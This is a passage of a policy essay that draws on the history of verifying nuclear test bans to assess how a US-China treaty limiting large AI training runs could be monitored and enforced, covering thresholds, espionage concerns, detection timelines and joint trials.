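Salt is the easiest material to excavate because water dissolves it. A five-kiloton test would need a cavity about 73 m across at a depth of 900 m. Dissolving that much salt takes about 1.4 million cubic meters of fresh water at the industry's usual ratio of seven volumes of water to one of salt. The evader then has to dispose of the brine unnoticed. The empty cavity may also close. Most of the 15 cavities that Soviet engineers created with nuclear explosions near Astrakhan in the 1980s closed completely within several years.

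Many countries would have to hide tests in hard rock. China's former test site at Lop Nur, for example, has no suitable salt. Small chemical explosions in hard rock have shown the seismic signal reduced by a factor of about 20 to 40. The National Research Council thinks a careful evader would count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and keep the yield below 500 tons. Hard rock also has cracks through which radioactive gas can escape.

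Decoupling is less effective for rapid vibrations, which travel well through the old, cold rock under much of Russia and all of North Korea. For a one-kiloton test, it weakens the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, but only 30 at 15 vibrations per second and 10 at 25. Stations within a few hundred kilometers can detect the rapid vibrations. In northeast China, seismologists have detected chemical explosions of only one or two tons from about 300 km away.

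The seismologists who advised the National Research Council concluded that the countries of most concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons by reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 100. They acknowledged that experts still disagree strongly about this. Their argument is much weaker for tests of a few hundred tons or less.

### Three inspections or seven

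None of this was clear in the early 1960s, and the negotiations centered on how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The United States first asked for about 20 visits in the Soviet Union. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. Daley gives the final positions in early 1963 as 7 for the United States and 3 for the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales link those two numbers to a separate dispute over how many automatic seismic stations to put on Soviet soil. In both accounts, the two sides were only a few visits apart.

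The difference between three and seven inspections still mattered on the evidence available then. American experts expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above, the level they had earlier proposed as a threshold. If there were 12 such events and one hidden test, inspectors who chose at random among the 13 and always recognized a test would find it 23 percent of the time with three visits and 54 percent with seven. With two hidden tests among 14 events, their chance of finding at least one would be 40 percent with three visits and 77 percent with seven.

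But whether 54 percent was enough, and how much spying the Soviet Union should tolerate in return, could not be settled by calculation. Daley calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Even a compromise on the number might not have saved the treaty, because support in the US Senate was doubtful. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200, nearly three times the factor later measured in the Sterling test.

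The two sides gave up on banning underground tests that summer. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans, where each country could monitor the others from outside, and it requires no inspections. To win over the American military, Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground testing. Over the next three decades, several countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

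Those tests provided the data the negotiators had lacked. Seismologists soon found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. By the late 1960s, comparing the two kinds of waves and using better instruments had made monitoring as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, but a comprehensive ban took almost 30 more years.

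### Rivals measure together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries could detect explosions that large, so the question was how accurately they could measure the yield from abroad. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same yield.

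American analysts knew this, but chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the low correction led to these accusations, and that with the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

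They also accuse officials of misusing the margin of error. The government described its measurements as accurate to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300. One official told Congress that a test measured at 150 could therefore really be 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of looking legal, and a cheat couldn't know beforehand which way the error would go. Seismologists could also combine measurements of different types of wave. With three independent measurements, each accurate to within a factor of two,

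combined uncertainty factor = 2^(1/√3) = about 1.5.

The first breakthrough on access came in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended testing, so the stations recorded no Soviet nuclear explosions in their first months. But their installation showed that Moscow would let American scientists bring instruments close to one of its most secret sites.

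The next year, members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions. American universities and the US Geological Survey then arranged their own network with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and planned about 20 stations.

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that needs a cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments tried out their methods on one nuclear test in each country. CORRTEX measured the test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was under it. Both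 results were within the stated margins of error, and American officials said the test had complied.

In 1990 the Bush administration stopped claiming "likely" violations, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new rules for on-site measurement. This is the best case for joint demonstrations because the question was narrow, the two sides could compare their methods on the same explosion, and relations between them were improving. But CORRTEX could not help find secret tests, because someone has to drill the hole for it in advance. A former Reagan official wrote that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, since arguing about CORRTEX would delay a complete ban.

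Van der Vink and Paine conclude that doubts about verification were mostly a cover for wanting to keep testing. Paine worked for the group that set up the 1986 stations, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Their strongest evidence is that the US government turned down stations that could have tested its claims and refused to release Soviet yield figures that Moscow was willing to publish.

A less famous set of trials did more to prepare for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which tested a worldwide exchange of seismic data in 1984 and 1991. A third trial began in 1995 and grew into the monitoring network for the treaty that followed.

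### The 1996 treaty and the Senate

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its seismic network is planned to have 170 stations, the same number that negotiators in Geneva discussed in 1960, and it performs much better than they expected theirs to. Members can also request an inspection, which 30 of the 51 states on the executive council must approve. Senator Jon Kyl, a leading opponent of the treaty, argued that states unfriendly to the United States could block inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) disputed this and noted that the treaty puts monitoring stations in parts of Russia and China that the United States could not reach alone.

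The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Shortly before, the Washington Post had reported that the CIA couldn't monitor small Russian tests precisely enough. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000), Russia might have carried out two nuclear explosions at its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, that September, but the CIA's data were too poor for a firm conclusion. The physicist Sidney Drell testified that the treaty was verifiable. But FAS also says that many supposedly undecided senators had already decided to vote no. If so, neither the CIA's doubts nor Drell's testimony could have changed many votes.

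In 2012, the National Research Council reported that the treaty's network could detect a 15-ton explosion at Novaya Zemlya, which would produce about the same seismic signal as a fully decoupled one-kiloton test. Detection had improved at the site that worried senators in 1999, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

### The June 2020 accusation

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Another official later gave the event's seismic magnitude as 2.75. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban.

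China's ambassador in Vienna denied the accusation, arguing that the test-ban organization's network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion and that this "fully demonstrates" the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Beijing said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own nuclear testing, which President Trump had ordered the previous October.

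The test-ban organization then reported that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and at estimated locations about 60 km from each other (CTBTO, 2026). The network can currently identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. Both events were far below that level, so the data couldn't show what had caused them. China's argument is therefore weak, because the absence of an identified explosion doesn't rule out a small one.

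The American case isn't strong either. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR found that the signal could fit an explosion or a natural earthquake. It estimated the apparent yield at 3 to 15 tons, according to Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*. If this was a decoupled explosion in hard rock, with a reduction factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be 60 to 600 tons. A hidden test of a few hundred tons is therefore physically possible, but the calculation assumes that there was an explosion. NORSAR had a good signal from only one station, in Kazakhstan, and couldn't determine the event's exact location. Nobody has announced finding radioactive material, which would be much more direct evidence.

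Inspectors might have learned more, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including the United States and China. Access like that of 1986 also looks unlikely for now. According to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026), by July 2026 China had detained Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, for more than 18 months on spying charges.

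In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments had held quiet talks about China's nuclear arsenal and the suspected tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests. Scientists are still collecting basic data on decoupling nearly 70 years after Latter proposed it.

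### A moving standard or a real gap

One explanation for the long dispute is that opponents of a ban raised their requirements whenever detection improved. In 1960 the United States offered a treaty that would have allowed underground tests below what it believed was about 20 kilotons. The network can now identify explosions 40 times smaller, and critics still consider that inadequate. This explanation fits the 1980s well, when the government kept citing uncertainty it could have reduced.

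Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the dominant American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Nobody has settled how much verification is enough, so each agreement depends on compromises and on who joins the coalition behind it. Agreements can be hard to reach for these reasons even when opponents act in good faith.

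The standard for verification also rose because the treaty became stricter. Under a ban on tests of any size, even the smallest test is a violation, and no instrument can verify that none has occurred. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms" for this reason.

The remaining gap could have military value. Liang cites the National Research Council's finding that tests below 100 tons could help a country check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield bombs. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve its designs. In *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2025) says covert tests could be very significant. He quotes a State Department report that China had frequently blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion.

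I think the first explanation is better for the 1980s and the second for 2020. Better evidence settled some questions, such as whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons and whether a country could easily hide a test of several kilotons. The argument then moved to smaller explosions. The gap is a weak reason for rejecting the CTBT, because without the treaty the United States can't request the inspections that might resolve cases like June 2020.

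People who work on AI verification use this history for different purposes. Milton cites the 1988 experiment as a model for joint trials of verification equipment. Daley uses the 1963 deadlock as a warning that monitoring technology won't determine how much uncertainty governments accept. He calls the comparison between nuclear and AI agreements "methodological, not strategic", because some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, and a race for a lasting lead in AI may offer no such basis for restraint.

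## Espionage, late detection and weak enforcement

Even if every device described so far worked perfectly, the United States and China could refuse to install them for fear of spying, discover a violation too late to matter, or discover it in time and do nothing.

### Access that reassures one side exposes the other

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because the inspectors would see things that would help a rival in a war. That access could remove each side's fear that the other will cheat, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit arms. Without an agreement, they spend more money on an arms race than they need to keep the same balance of power.

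Their model puts two limits on how open the inspected country can be. It has to be open enough that cheating would probably get caught. It must not be so open that the other side would rather use what it learns, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if

least openness that deters cheating ≤ greatest openness that is safe.

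If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the second limit would disappear, and a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The second limit also doesn't matter when satellites and spies can provide enough information from outside.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations, over arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. In one case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

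Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on battleships, which spies and newspapers could count. It opposed inspections of other forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military supplies were.

The third case ended in an agreement, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realized that equal access would expose American stealth technology to Soviet inspectors. It later proposed inspecting only one production plant, where a sensor would detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing details of other missiles. When the United States signed the treaty, American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

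These cases show that fear of spying can block an agreement, but they don't show how often it is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition is a problem only because this fear keeps inspections too weak to satisfy hawks, while Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks gives domestic politics a larger role.

### Where AI data centers fit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. If this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors might see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

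Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones and how widely each technology is used. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so many countries accepted inspectors at their nuclear plants. Technologies that are both hard to tell apart and widely used fall into what they call a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

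That conclusion is too strong for the example treaty. Vaynman and Volpe were writing about military AI systems, and their 24 technologies exclude components such as microprocessors. The example treaty covers every large training run, whoever orders it, so the verifier has to distinguish training from inference but not military from civilian use. Data centers belong somewhere in the middle of the first scale, because the buildings are conspicuous but satellites can't show what the chips are doing. They score badly on the second scale, because one data center may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

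A technology's position on these scales can change. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. States could make AI data centers easier to tell apart in a similar way, by giving groups of inference chips the slow outside connections described earlier. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But an intelligence agency would then need its own data center, which the other side would want to inspect.

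### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that these problems feed each other:

1. The prover fears that its rival will work out secrets from the compliance data, so it provides less.
2. With less data, the verifier is less sure that the prover is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty in the verifier's country use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the prover more afraid of spying.

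Advances in AI could speed up this loop, because analysts with a better model can infer more from the same records. They might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a list of the hours when its chips were busy, especially if they combine it with satellite images and job advertisements. The verifier can also store the records and analyze them again in a few years, so the prover has to guess what analysts could learn from them with future models.

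Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, predicted that using AI to monitor treaties would make agreements less likely. A host can fix a camera's direction and resolution, but it can't control what a human inspector notices and remembers. Vaynman calls the kind of control a host has over the camera "demonstrable control" and thinks AI offers very little of it, because states keep their algorithms secret and nobody can be sure what an algorithm has learned from the data.

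The loop doesn't have to run forever. Say the verifier asks for ten more kinds of record, and the prover responds by withdrawing five that it used to provide. The verifier asks for five others to make up for them, the prover withdraws two or three, and so on. The requests add up to

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20,

and the process settles down. If the prover instead withdrew 12 records for every ten requested, the requests would keep growing until the talks collapsed. Whether the loop settles therefore depends on how strongly each side reacts, and Daley says only that a stronger monitor "can" make agreement harder.

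History has examples of both outcomes. In Iraq, the United States kept demanding more access and Iraq kept resisting. In the INF talks, the United States reduced its demands and the two sides reached a deal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how access to nuclear sites expanded over decades. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, the strongest monitoring system has had no known major failure.

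Baker's evidence suggests that the loop doesn't always get worse. But that evidence covers only how well treaties worked, so it leaves out treaties that governments never signed for fear of spying. The loop is most dangerous when the prover thinks, as Iraq did, that what inspectors learn could bring down its government.

Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop but doesn't expect them to stop it. He calls the first "filterability", meaning that each monitoring channel should reveal only whether the prover is complying, and the prover should be able to check what the channel collected, stored and passed on. An AI auditor limited to four possible answers and taps that send only hashes are steps in this direction. Daley cites a method for measuring and reducing leaks. Researchers have demonstrated it on six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole treaty.

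The second is joint testing before governments settle on their negotiating positions. The testers would agree on a threat model beforehand, disclose who pays them, have independent teams repeat the tests and publish margins of error. A panel with security clearances would handle the most sensitive tests and release only its conclusions. Critics who wanted more access would then have to base their case on test results. Seismologists took two decades to do similar work for the nuclear test ban, and Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles.

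### When a violation comes to light after training

Battleships took years to build, so a navy that learned of a violation had time to respond. A training run on 100,000 chips reaches the example threshold in 29 days, and the operator can then copy a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. The copy can run on far fewer chips than were used to train it. Pour Demain ran a model with about 744 billion weights on eight. No search method could reliably find eight chips, and shutting down the original data center would not destroy the copy. Daley writes that a system that detects the run only at this stage is too late to serve as a warning.

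To stop a run before it finishes, the verifier needs

time to notice + time to investigate + time to respond < length of the run.

If these steps take 7, 30 and 60 days, they take 97 days in total. That is fast enough for a training run on 20,000 chips, which lasts about 145 days, but a run on 100,000 chips would end more than two months before the steps were complete. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, along with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

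The example treaty makes early detection harder because a run below the threshold is legal, so an operator caught halfway can say that the run was about to stop. Several proposals address this by adding a lower threshold at which supervision begins. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three set two thresholds. One of these, MIRI's draft, would monitor runs from 10^22 operations and ban them above 10^24. The other two would require a license from 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27. If the example treaty required monitoring from 10^24, a 145-day run would have to be under monitoring after a day and a half.

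### How a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that, for modern models, the computation required falls by a factor of about six each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, that it halves every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about ten by comparing models directly, but calls that method quite unreliable.

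In the example, a cheat now needs about 8,000 chips to finish the forbidden run in a year. To train an equally capable model later,

chips needed after t years = 8,000 / (yearly efficiency gain)^t.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.7 times | 3,000 | 1,100 | 400 |
| 6 times | 1,300 | 220 | 37 |
| 10 times | 800 | 80 | 8 |

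At the 2025 rate of sixfold a year, the cheat would need 1,300 chips after one year. Those chips would draw 1 to 2 MW, and the satellite-image program described earlier missed every data center of about that size. After three years, the chips needed would fit in five servers. Chips will also get faster, which the table doesn't account for.

The parties could keep the threshold at 10^26 and let increasingly capable models go undeclared, or lower it and search for much smaller sites. Baker favors updating thresholds to keep covering dangerous models, but the updates would have to be nearly automatic. If each reduction took two years to negotiate, the threshold could be 36 times too high by the time it changed.

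Nobody can set a reliable schedule for these updates, because past gains were uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. It also finds much smaller gains for very small training runs, so the last column may understate how many chips a cheat would need. But AI that does AI research could speed up the gains. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress became self-accelerating in 49 percent of cases without additional chips.

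How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If a state mainly wants to know about its rival's most advanced models, it should look for the largest runs, and the computation used for these has increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability has a much bigger problem, because reaching that level takes less and less computation.

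A training threshold also misses improvements from inference. A model often gives better answers when it uses more computation on each question, for example by reasoning for longer. A state could therefore stop training just below the threshold and run the finished model with more computation per question. In a year, a data center with 20,000 chips can do 2.5 times as much computation for inference as the treaty allows for an undeclared training run. Two of the eight proposals also cap computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, which correspond to 25,000 and 250,000 chips in the example. A speed cap can cover both training and inference, but it would also restrict ordinary services.

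Governments could instead try to slow the efficiency gains by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including ways to find secret projects and monitor high-risk organizations. These checks would give verifiers more access to researchers and their unpublished ideas, where states and companies have the most to hide.

### Who would respond, and how

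Detection deters a cheat only if the cheat expects someone to act on it. The earlier condition for deterrence therefore needs another factor:

chance of detection × chance of a response × cost of the response to the cheat > expected gain.

If the verifier catches 95 percent of violations but a violator sees a 40 percent chance that getting caught will bring a response, the violator expects a 38 percent chance of facing one. Perfect detection would raise that only to 40 percent.

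Four of the eight proposals include kill switches that disable chips. Three include licenses in the chips' built-in software, so that a chip stops working unless its license is renewed. An advantage of licenses is that the verifier can respond just by not renewing them. But a government that accepted this would give its rival the power to shut down part of its economy, and Beijing already accuses Nvidia of building shutdown features into its chips.

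Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut the power to a whole data center, which they consider reliable because all its chips are in one place. It works for a government policing companies on its own territory. But if the Chinese government ordered the forbidden run, Chinese guards would control the switch, and the United States couldn't cut the power without force or sabotage. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't specify what should happen after a violation.

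Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on penalties that increase in steps, such as stricter inspections and then the loss of access to the other country's market. Small penalties are believable because they do little harm to the country imposing them, but they won't deter a government that expects a lasting lead in AI. The United States bombed, sanctioned and finally invaded Iraq, but using force against China, a nuclear power, would be far more dangerous.

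The most believable response to cheating is for the other side to stop complying too, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. How well this protects the victim depends on what it has given up. Under the example treaty, neither country has slowed down, so a state that discovers a secret training run has lost some warning time and can respond by speeding up. If both countries had agreed to halt training, the honest state would have to restart its data centers while the cheat already had the model. A treaty that requires only declarations can therefore survive with much weaker enforcement than a halt.

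Governments may also hesitate to reveal a violation because the evidence would expose a spy or a secret satellite. Vaynman notes that commercial satellite images avoid this problem. Records signed by the prover's own data center would too, since the verifier could publish them without revealing an intelligence source.

Some skeptics think no design could solve the enforcement problem. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order the United States calls stable, and that such opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. But that argument would also rule out the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed despite their opposed aims. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in War on the Rocks, find that arms control is possible in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

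Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises a narrower and more convincing objection, that enforcement doesn't matter until both sides are open to a deal. Daley accepts this, writing that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

### What a joint trial could answer

When an objection is technical, for example that a tap might miss a cable, engineers can measure how often that happens and improve the tap. The objections in this section are about what governments want to hide, how much risk they accept and how they would respond to a violation. A joint US-Chinese trial could still partly answer them.

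A test with a mock data center could provide the most information about spying. The organizers could invent 20 yes-or-no secrets about the data center, such as whether the navy uses a particular group of chips. Each country's analysts would then try to guess the secrets from the compliance records and public information such as satellite images. Someone guessing at random would get about ten right, with only a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more. The organizers should repeat the test a year later, using newer AI models on the same records. A good result would show only that these records hid these secrets from these analysts. It wouldn't guarantee that a real data center's secrets were safe, but it would be more evidence than either government has now.

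The trial could also measure response time. A red team would start an undeclared run on a random day, and the organizers would record how long the verifier took to notice it, how long both sides took to agree on the facts, and how long officials took to choose a response from the agreed list. This could reveal a procedure that takes 97 days when only 29 are available. The trial couldn't show whether either president would impose the penalty on the other country.

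A trial could help less with deciding how fast to lower the computation threshold. Each year, both countries could train a model to the same test score with as little computation as possible, then adjust the threshold based on the smallest amount used. But neither would want to reveal its most efficient methods to its rival, so the results would probably understate how fast the threshold needs to fall.
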